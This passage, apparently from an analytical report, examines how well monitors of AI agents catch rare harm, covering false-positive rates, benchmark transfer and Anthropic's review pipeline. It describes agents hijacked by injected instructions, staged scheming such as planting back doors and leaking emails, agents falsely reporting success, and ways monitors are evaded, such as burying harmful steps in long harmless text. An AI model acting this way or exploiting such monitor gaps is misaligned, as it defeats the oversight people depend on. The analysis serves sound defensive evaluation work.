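Agents constantly get new tools, so Abbasi and colleagues tested the detectors with some or all tool names hidden. When all the names were hidden, the logistic regression's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and the neural network's rose from 4.5% to 74%. When every tool was familiar, the neural network outperformed the logistic regression, which outperformed an even simpler model that ignored tool names. Those advantages had disappeared once about half of the tool calls were unfamiliar, and the order reversed with fewer familiar tools.

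The neural network had a special input for unknown tools, but it never appeared in the training trajectories, so its effect on the score was arbitrary. Randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with this input during training mostly solved the problem, and the false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% however many names were hidden.

Thresholds still aren't safe to reuse across fields. Abbasi and colleagues tested another detector, which converted the text of each step into numbers and so could handle a new tool's name like any other text. They tested it on each of five fields after training it on the other four. In three fields, its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%. In the other two, it caught far fewer attacks.

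Detectors trained on AgentDrift did even worse on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real models doing office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in a simulated environment. Their AUROCs were all between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. The logistic regression flagged 22% of both the harmless and the hijacked runs. The same kinds of detector reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the runs do contain usable signs of hijacking. But at least some of those signs are artificial, because five fixed phrases appeared in nearly every hijacked run and in no harmless one.

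Language models trained as monitors can have this problem too. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to recognize insecure code. It caught all the insecure code in the test with a false-positive rate of 3%, but missed 86% of the coding cases in which a model had exploited a loophole in its task.

One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer. It prompts a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Abbasi and colleagues gave it the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the tool outputs containing the planted instructions. Without training on either benchmark, it had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with both models they tried, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. That score may be slightly too high, since Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

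At a 2% attack rate, most of AlignmentCheck's alarms would be false. With Llama, it flagged 90% of the hijacked runs and 17% of the harmless ones, for a precision of 9.6%. With Claude, it flagged only 3.8% of harmless runs on AgentDojo, for a precision of 32%, but 31% on AgentDrift, where precision fell to 5.4%. A company that had tested the Claude version only on AgentDojo would have underestimated the false alarms on AgentDrift by a factor of about eight.

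These experiments show that a detector's result on one benchmark is weak evidence of how well it will work on a company's own agents, even when the AUROC is close to 1. They cover one pair of benchmarks and only 392 harmless AgentDojo runs, so they don't show that every trained detector will fail elsewhere.

### Reworking StepShield

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) recalculated precision for a lower base rate in *StepShield*, but the rate they chose was still very high. They collected 127 patterns of harmful agent behavior, including data theft and hidden back doors, and had language models write trajectories based on them. Their preferred monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, judged each step in context. It caught 95.4% of harmful trajectories and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. At a base rate of 8.1%, its precision would be 60%.

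The paper calls a base rate of 8.1% realistic and conservative because other studies report higher failure rates, but at least some of those come from tests designed to provoke unsafe behavior. That rate is plausible for the reckless shortcuts that agents take in tests, but not for planting a back door in ordinary work. Anthropic's searches for break-ins found rates between 1 in 23,500 and 1 in 69 million.

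The table shows precision at lower base rates for this monitor and for o4-mini, which caught 88% of harmful trajectories and flagged 0.9% of harmless ones.

| Base rate | GPT-4.1-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| 8.1% | 60% | 90% |
| 1% | 15% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017% | 0.10% |

In the bottom row, GPT-4.1-mini raises about 5,900 false alarms for every true one, and o4-mini raises about 1,000. Felicia and colleagues preferred GPT-4.1-mini for its combination of recall and cost. It is also slightly more accurate on a test set that is half harmful, at 95% compared with 94%. When harm is rare, o4-mini is the better choice for most companies because it raises far fewer false alarms and has only slightly lower recall.

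The evidence for that comparison is thin. The false-positive rates come from only 108 harmless trajectories, so 5.6% means six false alarms and 0.9% means one. With six in 108, the true rate could easily be between 2.6% and 11.6%, and the 60% precision could be between 42% and 77%. StepShield also contains 6,657 other harmless trajectories, but the published error rates don't use them. The 108 were written as counterparts to harmful trajectories, with the same task done honestly, so they may be harder or easier to classify than everyday work.

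StepShield also shows how false alarms can inflate recall. A monitor with 847 text-matching rules caught 86% of the harmful trajectories but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. On average, its first flag in a harmful trajectory came five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Many of its successes were therefore false alarms that happened to fall in a harmful trajectory. Its F1 of 0.65 is worse than it looks, because flagging every trajectory would have scored 0.67.

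### How many harmless cases a test needs

If a monitor raises no false alarms in n independent harmless cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n (the rule of three), so a small test is weak evidence of a low rate. For the 825 harmless AgentDrift trajectories, the limit is about 0.4%.

The table applies this to a monitor with 90% recall that checks a million trajectories, ten of them harmful. The last two columns assume the false-positive rate is at its upper limit.

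| Harmless cases tested, no false alarms | Upper limit | False alarms in a million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 1.2% | 11,500 | 0.08% |
| 825 | 0.36% | 3,600 | 0.25% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 47% |

The 300,000 cases in the last row have to be representative, and they are enough only if none of them raises a false alarm. With one false alarm the company needs about 470,000 cases, and with two about 630,000. A good monitor can also fail the test by chance. If its true false alarm rate is 1 in 200,000, half the maximum allowed, it has only a 22% chance (e^(−1.5)) of raising no false alarms in 300,000 cases.

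The first row corresponds to a monitor that Uber uses on its employees' AI agents, described in *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026). On the paper's benchmark, the monitor caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, which the paper reports as perfect precision. By the rule of three, it could still raise about 115 false alarms across the 10,000 sessions Uber processes each day.

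In production, human analysts judged 49% of the monitor's alerts to be false, 17% to be real but harmless (mostly from Uber's own security testers), and 34% to be real problems. The false alarms came largely from complicated sessions, such as those analyzing a large codebase. Precision was this high partly because the most common problem, agents exposing passwords and other credentials, isn't very rare. Li and colleagues say their benchmark wasn't meant to match the mix of cases in production, so its results don't contradict the production results, but nobody could have used them to predict the production results.

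### Testing on real traffic

The harmless cases should come from the company's own traffic, because testers can't guess which innocent behavior will set off a monitor or how often it occurs. For example, gu-log (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that approves or blocks an agent's actions, on 10,000 real tool calls. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of them and the full system 0.4%.

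*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the same system on 128 prompts that deliberately left the scope or risk of the task unclear. It wrongly blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions, or 19.8%, as besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports. That is about 50 times the rate on real traffic. Both rates can be right, because ambiguous cases are valuable for finding weaknesses, but only ordinary traffic shows how many false alarms to expect. (They are rates per action, so they can't go into the formulas for whole trajectories.)

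A sample of real traffic has to be large, recent, and drawn from different kinds of task. It won't include tools that agents get after it is collected.

Real traffic may also contain harmful trajectories that nobody has noticed. If the company treats the whole sample as harmless, it will count some true flags as false alarms. Suppose both the base rate and the false-positive rate are 1 in 100,000, and recall is 90%. In 300,000 trajectories, the company should expect about three false alarms and 2.7 true flags. Counting all of them as false alarms would nearly double the measured false-positive rate. The company might then raise the threshold and miss the cases it wanted to catch. With a false-positive rate of 1%, there would be about 3,000 false alarms, so miscounting the 2.7 true flags would barely change the measured rate.

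Hidden harm therefore matters most for the best monitors, where checking for it also takes the least work. Reading six flagged trajectories carefully takes hours at most, though a reviewer who doesn't recognize a harmful one will still count it as a false alarm. Harmful trajectories that the monitor misses hardly affect the estimated false-positive rate, since this example would have fewer than one, on average, among the 300,000 trajectories. They do lower recall, which this kind of sample can't measure.

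Curated test data can also be mislabeled, which makes correct detections look like false alarms. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined eight apparent false alarms. In one of them, the detector had correctly flagged an explicit request to build software for hijacking a vehicle's controls, which the data set had mislabeled as harmless.

A company might test its monitor only on trajectories it has already confirmed as harmless, to keep hidden harm out of the sample, but this can cause a bigger error. If the monitor didn't flag any of those trajectories when they were selected, the test will find no false alarms, because the selection has already excluded them. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, point out that the safe trajectories a monitor accepts are poor examples of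 the safe trajectories it flags. The sample has to be random, and reviewers should look at the flagged trajectories in it before removing anything.

### Scoring at a fixed review budget

The threshold must produce no more flags than reviewers can read. If they can read K flags from N trajectories and harm is rare, nearly every flag will be false, so the false-positive rate can be at most about K / N. The useful measure is the monitor's recall at that rate.

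For each monitor in their misuse monitoring benchmark, Pramod and colleagues looked for the threshold that caught the most attacks while flagging at most 10% of harmless trajectories. Because the limit applies only to harmless trajectories, a company can set the threshold on its own traffic without knowing the base rate.

But a 10% false alarm rate allows 100,000 false alarms in a million trajectories. A company that can read only 100 flags needs a rate of at most 0.01%, and a monitor that catches 96% of attacks at 10% might catch very few at 0.01%. The benchmark is too small to test this. Its two main sets of harmless trajectories contain 583 and 947 cases, so a single false alarm in either set means a rate of at least 0.1%.

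Some monitors can't meet even the 10% false-positive budget. When a monitor gives its highest score to many harmless trajectories, no threshold can separate them from the harmful ones. One monitor that judged the combined intent of all the tasks couldn't get its false-positive rate on hijackings below 63%, and another couldn't get below 86%. Strict budgets make this much more common. If a monitor scores from 1 to 10 and gives one harmless trajectory in 1,000 a 10, it can't meet a budget of 1 in 10,000.

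Choosing the threshold on the test data also makes results look better than they are. Pramod and colleagues did this for their main results, then checked the effect on one measure, the share of attacks that a monitor first flags at the right time. For split-up requests, this share fell by about 12 percentage points on average when they set the threshold on separate trajectories.

Some studies fix the share of all trajectories that a monitor may flag. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) did this for agents that report success after failing at a task. When flagging 10% of trajectories, a simple statistical detector caught 72% of these cases and the best language model caught 13%. Half of the detector's flags were right. For that to be possible, about 7% of the trajectories must have been false successes:

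0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72 ≈ 0.07

A monitor's precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate, even if it catches every harmful trajectory. If ten in a million trajectories are harmful and the monitor flags 10% of all trajectories, its precision is at most 0.01%. If it flags only 0.01% of them, its precision could be as high as 10%.

### A checklist for published results

Some of these checks come from the recommendations of Abbasi and colleagues, and the others follow from the calculations above.

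1. Find the recall and the false-positive rate at the same threshold. AUROC or F1 alone isn't enough to calculate precision.
2. Check what "false-positive rate" means. Yan and colleagues use the term for the 39–58% of alarms that were false in their tests, which is one minus the precision. Also check whether the rate is per action or per trajectory.
3. Recalculate precision for your own base rate, and again for rates ten times higher and ten times lower.
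4. Count the harmless test cases. If there were no false alarms, divide 3 by that number and use the result as the false-positive rate in a pessimistic calculation.
5. Look at where the harmless cases came from and how many were hard negatives. Prefer separate false-positive rates for ordinary cases, hard negatives and failed attacks.
6. Make sure the testers fixed the threshold before they saw the test data.
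7. Look for a test on a second source of data and on unfamiliar tools. If a simple word-based detector does nearly as well as the monitor, the test may be too easy.
8. Multiply the false-positive rate by the number of trajectories you monitor each day, and compare the result with the number of flags your reviewers can read.

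## Testing whether the monitor catches what has almost never happened

A sample of ordinary traffic is nearly useless for measuring recall, because that requires finding the harmful trajectories the monitor missed. In the million-trajectory example, a reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged trajectories would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the harmful one.

Testers therefore make their own harmful cases, mostly synthetic attacks. A language model may write the whole trajectory, including invented tool results, or researchers may give a real agent a secret harmful assignment and then delete the assignment from the record. Testers also use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave.

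### How staged attacks differ from real ones

An agent assigned a secret goal often reveals it. When Storf and colleagues looked at how their monitors caught scheming, one clue was that agents wrote code comments about making a change "subtle". An agent with its own reasons for hiding would probably leave such comments out, so recall on staged attacks can overstate recall on real ones. Other clues would be harder to avoid, such as needlessly complicated code or a mismatch between what the agent told the user and what it did.

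A test can also underestimate a monitor. Most of the real misbehavior companies have found was careless, while testers often pick attacks for their stealth, so a monitor may do better on real cases than on the test, at least until agents become more careful.

Cleaning the test data can inflate the monitor's measured recall. Testers who generate thousands of attacks use a model to filter out the ones in which nothing harmful happened. If that filter relies on the same signs as the monitor, it will also discard the attacks the monitor would have missed. Storf and colleagues avoided this by giving the filter the agent's plan, so it only had to check whether the agent had carried it out.

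Defining harm by motive causes trouble when testers try to fool the monitor. If an agent's reasoning reveals that it planted a flaw on purpose, testers can most easily get the trajectory past the monitor by deleting that reasoning. What remains could be an honest mistake, so it's unclear whether the monitor was wrong to pass it. It is better to stage attacks with a result that a program can verify, such as a working back door.

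### Monitors built from invented scheming

Storf and colleagues tested whether monitors built only from invented cases would work in more realistic settings. They wrote a broad definition of scheming and had language models turn it into 2,000 trajectories, half of them harmless. For 1,000, one model wrote the entire trajectory and revised it in response to another model's ratings of its realism. For the other 1,000, one model played the agent while another made up the results of its tool calls.

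The test set had 7,500 trajectories, again half of them harmless, from five environments in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked as agents. In one environment, the agent had to add storage to a cloud system and secretly create a back door with administrator rights. In another, it scheduled a meeting and secretly forwarded sensitive emails to an outsider. Automatic checks determined whether the harmful part had succeeded. The researchers left out the trajectories that failed this check, about 49% of those with a secret assignment, so the results don't show how well the monitors catch failed attempts.

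The main measure was partial AUROC, here the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 20%. Guessing would score 0.1 and a perfect monitor 1. The researchers tried 15 prompts with each of three models and kept the combinations that did best on the invented cases. On the test set, these scored 0.853 and 0.866, depending on which half of the invented cases the researchers had used to select them. The invented cases apparently share some features with the staged scheming in the test.

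More work on the prompts mostly didn't help, and some of it made the monitors worse because they began to fit quirks of the invented data. Training an open model, Kimi K2.6, on the same cases did no better than choosing a good prompt for it. The artificiality of the invented cases probably isn't the whole problem, since a monitor tuned on 1,000 separate trajectories from the test environments scored only 0.81.

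These scores can't show whether the monitors would work for rare schemes. A monitor could have no recall at all at false-positive rates below 2.7%, perfect recall above that, and still reach

(20% − 2.7%) / 20% ≈ 0.87

No real monitor is likely to behave like this. But a company with a small review budget needs recall at false-positive rates below 0.1%, and those rates make up only 0.5% of the range that the score averages over. The test set's 3,750 harmless trajectories are also too few to confirm a false-positive rate below about 0.08%, even if none of them raised a false alarm.

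### Anthropic's recall tests

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, gives the most detailed public recall figures from a company. When the update appeared in April, employees were using the model heavily for coding and research. Anthropic ran two monitors on their traffic, and both could read the agent's private reasoning, which Storf and colleagues had withheld from theirs.

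One monitor read only what the agent wrote. It flagged all three model organisms it was tested on, and 96% of conversations from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent works on an ordinary task while pursuing a secret harmful one. The rate was about the same (97%) after direct mentions of the secret goal were removed from the agent's reasoning. Recall was only 72% on single pieces of reasoning by a model that researchers had prompted to play a misaligned character. In some of the misses, the character considered a harmful action and then decided against it.

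The other monitor also read the prompts. Anthropic tested an early version and a later one that reasons before it answers:

| Test set | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behavior | 92% | 100% |
| Attacks that people made in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts with reckless behavior or a security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
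| The three sets above, after 400,000 tokens of harmless text | 77% | 87% |
| SHADE-Arena, agent reasons before acting | 94% | 97% |
| SHADE-Arena, agent doesn't reason first | 89% | 94% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, 69 runs where the agent achieved its harmful goal | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard, 20 cases | 90% | 87% |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 68% | 63% |
| The same cases with 200,000 such tokens before and after | 5% | 32% |
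| *Ordinary internal traffic flagged* | *0.3%* | *1%* |

The later version caught every synthetic transcript but only five of the seven real ones. Seven cases are far too few to prove a difference, since the true recall on real transcripts could be anywhere from 29% to 96%. Still, lower recall on real transcripts is what we would expect if synthetic attacks don't resemble real harm.

The monitor's recall on Minimal-LinuxBench rose from 70% to 93%, but the share of ordinary traffic it flagged more than tripled. If nearly all of that traffic was harmless, and similar in both periods, the likelihood ratio fell from about 230 to 93. The later version is better for a company that can check the extra flags, but worse for one that already gets more flags than it can read.

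Adding long stretches of harmless text lowered recall the most. On MonitorBench Hard, the later version's recall fell from 87% to 63% when the harmful part came after 200,000 tokens of ordinary work, and to 32% when the same amount also followed it. Anthropic considers the 32% less relevant because its monitor runs many times during a long transcript, so it often reads a harmful act before much text follows it. That reason seems fair, but it doesn't apply to the 63%. With 20 cases, the true figure could be between about 40% and 80%. The invented trajectories that Storf and colleagues used had typical lengths of 4,500 and 21,800 tokens, so good results on such data don't show that a monitor will work in a long session.

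### Agents that try to stay unnoticed

These percentages are averages over the attacks that testers included, but a scheming agent would choose its own. Suppose a monitor catches nine kinds of attack every time and a tenth kind never. A test with equal numbers of each gives a recall of 90%, but the monitor would catch nothing from an agent that knows about the tenth kind and uses only that.

A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system. The later monitor largely held up against 7.5 of the ten attack strategies (Anthropic's count includes a half), but its recall against the most effective one was about 0%. An attacker who knew the monitor's weaknesses could therefore evade it almost every time.

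Anthropic says its agents don't know the monitoring system's most important weaknesses. When researchers asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess them, the models didn't name the ones Anthropic was most worried about. Anthropic also left details of these weaknesses out of the public report to keep them out of future training data. It therefore treats gaps in its monitoring more as a fixed loss of recall than as something an agent will find and use to avoid detection.

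This is good evidence if the model answers honestly. But a scheming model would have a reason to guess badly, and it could still learn the weaknesses later from the monitor's code. The argument also has to be rechecked for every new model.

Model organisms could test careful concealment, but most of Anthropic's were not built for it. The latest one planted bugs in code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit, in which researchers and AI investigators look for bad behavior before release, missed this model because the audit never produced those conditions. The monitor caught the harmful behavior, but researchers had not trained the model to hide it, so this is little evidence that the monitor would catch a model that hid what it was doing. Only one earlier exercise, with the much weaker Claude Haiku 3.5, involved extensive work to make the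 bad trait hard to discover.

### From a flag to a person

A flag is useful only if someone acts on it, and companies usually filter flags again before people see them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organization GovAI, criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer after the later filtering.

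Anthropic's April update reports one small test of this. Staff inserted the five transcripts from the internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four of them. With only five cases, the stage's true recall could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic didn't run the same test on its other monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall. It also didn't test the whole pipeline on transcripts designed to evade it. So GovAI's criticism still mostly applies.

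According to GovAI, OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. Testing on these real cases has a considerable advantage over testing on synthetic ones, but employees may notice only obvious harm. For example, a set of 100 harmful trajectories might contain 20 obvious ones and 80 subtle ones. If employees report ten of the obvious ones, and the monitor catches all 20 obvious ones but none of the subtle ones, it will flag every case the employees reported and still have a recall of 20%.

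GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human reviewers.
3. Report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate.
4. Report how long it takes to detect an attack.
5. Make synthetic attacks similar to the attacks that a real misaligned model might carry out.

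Multiplying the first three fractions gives the recall of the whole process, if the attacks are realistic and the unmonitored traffic isn't more dangerous than the rest. The fourth matters because this kind of monitoring happens after the agent has acted, so a correct flag that arrives a week late may not help if the agent has stolen data.

Gaps in a monitor's coverage are easy to overlook. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January break-in that Anthropic missed at first because its first search did not include the set of transcripts containing it. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks, which it had not noticed earlier. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed either problem.

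### How much harm the pipeline could be missing

Suppose a company's pipeline has found ten harmful trajectories, and reviewers have confirmed them. If the recall of the whole pipeline is r, the expected number it missed is

10 × (1 − r) / r

The table shows this calculation for three sets of assumptions. The monitor's recall comes from Anthropic's results, and the second stage's recall comes from its test with five transcripts. The reviewers' rates are guesses, and the lowest is based on Shenoy and colleagues' auditors.

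| | Monitor | Second stage | Reviewers | Whole pipeline | Harmful trajectories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 97% | 99% | 90% | 86% | about 2 |
| Middle | 87% | 80% | 70% | 49% | about 10 |
| Pessimistic | 63% | 28% | 50% | 9% | about 100 |

The company has found the same ten trajectories in every row, but the estimated number it has missed varies more than sixtyfold. Most of that variation comes from the second stage's recall. If the company staged 100 realistic attacks instead of five and the second stage passed 80 of them on, that stage's recall would probably lie between 71% and 87%. Using 71% instead of 28% in the bottom row would reduce the estimate from about 100 missed trajectories to about 35.

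Even the pessimistic row holds only if the missed trajectories resemble the ones in the tests. If some agents can evade the monitor completely, none of the ten trajectories it found came from them, so an estimate made by scaling up those ten leaves them out.

### Would a higher risk have shown up?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on more than recall. It first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. It then argues that unnoticed, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained the current models and its alignment assessment. The report claims only that Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a model existed anyway, which is consistent with the recall results.

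The April update also gives evidence from real use. It says that the pipeline brought several of the most important dangerous actions by Mythos Preview to researchers' attention, as well as some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. However, two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs were flagged but never reached a researcher. Staff also spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing, some of them chosen at random, and found few important cases that the automated scoring had missed. Such reading is a useful check for common problems but a weak one for rare ones. At ten minutes each, a person can read 300 transcripts in 50 hours, and finding nothing in 300 random ones rules out only rates above 1%.

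METR has doubted for some time that these methods are sensitive enough. In a March review of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment, which may miss bad behavior if the model can tell it is being tested. Anthropic answered in April that real internal use does not have this problem, but acknowledged that such use may be less varied and less extreme than its tests.

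The August report got a harsher review from METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

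Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged its argument and did not measure recall themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

A likelihood ratio can express their doubt about the methods. Suppose Anthropic's methods would lead to a finding of low risk 95% of the time when the risk was low. That finding would multiply the odds of low risk by only about 1.6 if the methods also produced it 60% of the time when the risk was high, but by 19 if they did so just 5% of the time. Nobody knows whether the true rate is closer to 60% or 5%, and we can't tell from the published tests because they contain so few attacks by agents that were trying hard to hide.

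Harmful plans are rare partly because agents have limited ability, which won't last. A more capable agent could do more damage and would probably be better at avoiding a monitor, so a monitor with 97% recall against this year's agents may have much lower recall against next year's.

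## Filtering flags down to what people can read

Monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Reading every flagged transcript, at ten minutes each, would take more than 400 people working full time. Software therefore has to dismiss all but about one in 2,000, and it can dismiss transcripts that contain real harmful plans.

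### From a cheap first pass to a person

The usual solution is to review in stages. A check that uses little compute runs on everything, a stronger one runs only on what the first flags, another model summarizes what remains, and people read the most worrying cases.

Running a thorough check only on the transcripts that a cheap check flags saves a lot of money. Suppose the cheap check costs a tenth of a cent per transcript and the thorough one costs ten cents (both invented prices). Running the thorough check on 100 million transcripts would cost $10 million. Running the cheap check on all of them and the thorough one on 100,000 flagged transcripts would cost $110,000. The first check can be very simple. In Anthropic's wider scan, a search for signs of internet access removed 98% of the transcripts.

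Every stage also loses some harmful trajectories. If each of four stages keeps 90% of the harmful trajectories that reach it, only 66% get through all four. A later stage can't correct an earlier miss, because it never receives the trajectory. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold for flagging, since a false alarm there only means one more reading by a model, while a miss is usually permanent.

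### When likelihood ratios multiply

Two filtering stages can separate harmful from harmless trajectories much better than one. Suppose the first flags 90% of harmful trajectories and 1% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 90. The second, tested separately, flags 80% and 0.1%, a ratio of 800. Multiplying these to get a ratio of 72,000 for trajectories flagged by both assumes that the two stages make errors independently.

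That is correct only if the stages err independently, among both harmful and harmless trajectories, as with signs within a trajectory. In a million trajectories with ten harmful ones, independent stages would let through about 7 harmful and 10 harmless trajectories, for a precision of 42%.

But two language models reading the same record tend to make the same mistakes. In the worst case, the first stage flags every harmless trajectory that the second stage would flag, perhaps because both react to authorized security tests. The second stage would then pass 1,000 of the first stage's 10,000 false alarms instead of 10. Precision would be 0.7%, and the combined likelihood ratio would be 720, a hundredth of the expected figure. The first stage would have reduced the amount of computation without removing any of the false alarms that the second would have raised by itself.

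Dependence between the two stages' errors has much less effect on recall. With these numbers, the stages together catch 72% of harmful trajectories if they err independently, and between 70% and 80% however their errors are related.

The formula that always works uses the second stage's error rates on the trajectories it will actually receive:

combined likelihood ratio = (r₁ / f₁) × (r₂ / f₂)

Here r₁ and f₁ are the first stage's recall and false-positive rate, and r₂ and f₂ are the second stage's rates among trajectories the first stage flagged. A company should therefore test its second stage on real flags from the first rather than on a fresh sample of traffic. It can also reduce the overlap by giving the second stage different evidence, such as a record of which security tests the company has authorized or the result of rerunning the task.

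### Anthropic's pipeline

Anthropic's April risk update gives the coverage of its two monitors, which both used Claude Opus 4.6. The first monitor reads only what the agent wrote. It covers all such output from the most common scaffolds (the programs that run agents) and 5% of other output that shows signs of tool use. It flagged 1.2% of the traffic it read.

The second monitor also sees the task's history in the prompts. It checks everything the first monitor flagged, plus a separate sample: 25% of outputs in which an agent on a common scaffold takes an action, 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic. It flagged 0.3% to 1% of what it checked, depending on the version. The separate sample means the pipeline can catch cases that the first monitor missed.

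Sampling 25% of actions covers more than 25% of trajectories. If an agent takes ten actions and the monitor samples each independently, the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. A sample taken late in a trajectory also includes the earlier steps. But at a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance of sampling at least one action is only 2% for ten actions and 33% for 200.

A second stage then filters out common kinds of false alarm. It removes 95% of flags from the monitor that reads prompts. Next, a model uses hierarchical summarization to find the most worrying actions, summarizing the material piece by piece and then summarizing the summaries. About 30 summaries a week from the prompt monitor reach a researcher, and people read on the order of 50 trajectories a week in all. In the small test, the second stage surfaced four of the five planted transcripts.

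The filter can also discard real problems that aren't the kind it prioritizes. Anthropic thinks the two mass deletions of computing jobs never reached a researcher because the second stage focuses on the most dangerous kinds of plan. This may be a sensible priority, but a company that measures only how well its pipeline finds sabotage won't notice the other real problems it discards.

The human part of the process had changed little by August. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the second monitor had moved to a newer model, Opus 4.8, and read roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds at some point, but the pipeline still surfaced about 50 trajectories a week. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%, and a better filter wouldn't have helped with transcripts that no monitor read.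 Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps".

The figure of 100,000 weekly flags covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, where monitors flag one to two transcripts in every thousand. Pistillo and colleagues infer that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and that people read between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of them. The flag rate looks much lower than in April, but the two may not be comparable, because the April rates seem to be for single exchanges between the agent and its tools or users. A rate per transcript should normally be higher, since any exchange in a transcript can trigger a flag, so Anthropic has probably changed its monitors or its way of counting.

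Pistillo and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's own reporting that 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding trajectories went to people for review. That is 100 to 1,000 out of every ten million, a share 10 to 200 times larger than Anthropic's. The companies count different kinds of record, and OpenAI's figure covers only coding, so the larger share doesn't show that OpenAI's review is more thorough.

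### One week from traffic to human review

The table shows a hypothetical week in a pipeline like Anthropic's, with ten harmful transcripts among 100 million. Harmful transcripts are a hundred times rarer here than in the earlier example with a million trajectories.

| Step | Transcripts | Harmful ones | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents produce | 100 million | 10 | Traffic inferred from disclosed flags; harmful ones assumed |
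| Monitors flag | 100,000 | 9 | Flags disclosed; 90% recall assumed |
| Filter keeps | 5,000 | 8.1 | 95% cut disclosed for one monitor, assumed for all flags; 90% recall assumed |
| Summaries surface | 50 | 7.2 | Transcripts disclosed; recall set so that this step and the filter together keep 80% |
| Reviewers confirm | 5 | 5 | 70% recognition and no false accusations assumed |

Of the 50 transcripts that people read, 7.2 are harmful, a precision of 14%. Recall is 72% before human review and 50% after it.

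This is an optimistic result for such a rare target. The monitors alone leave about 11,000 false alarms for every harmful transcript. Most of the improvement comes from assuming that the filter and summaries can discard 99.95% of the flags while losing only a fifth of the harmful ones. The evidence for that assumption is a test that kept four of five planted transcripts. If only 28% of the harmful flags were kept, the low end of that test's range, 2.5 of the 50 transcripts would be harmful (5% precision), and recall before human review would be 25%. If the later stages were no better than picking flags at random, a harmful transcript would reach a reviewer about once every four years.

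The base rate matters just as much. With one harmful transcript a week instead of ten, precision falls to 1.4%. If ten in a million transcripts were harmful, as in the earlier example, there would be 1,000 harmful ones a week. People could read at most 5% of them, even if every transcript they read were harmful.

If companies reported the figures that GovAI recommends, outsiders could replace several of these assumptions with measurements.

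### Setting the threshold by cost

The costs of review and of harm determine how low precision can fall before reading a flag stops paying. Let p be the probability that a flagged trajectory is harmful, H the cost of the harm that a review would avert, and C the cost of the review. Reading it pays on average if

p × H > C, or p > C / H

If a review costs $50 and would avert a $5 million harm, the threshold is 50 / 5,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. The first example monitor's precision of 0.09% is far above this. Reading one of its flags costs $50 and averts about $4,500 of harm on average. At a base rate of ten in a million, reading trajectories at random would break even, because a million reviews would cost $50 million and avert ten harms totaling $50 million.

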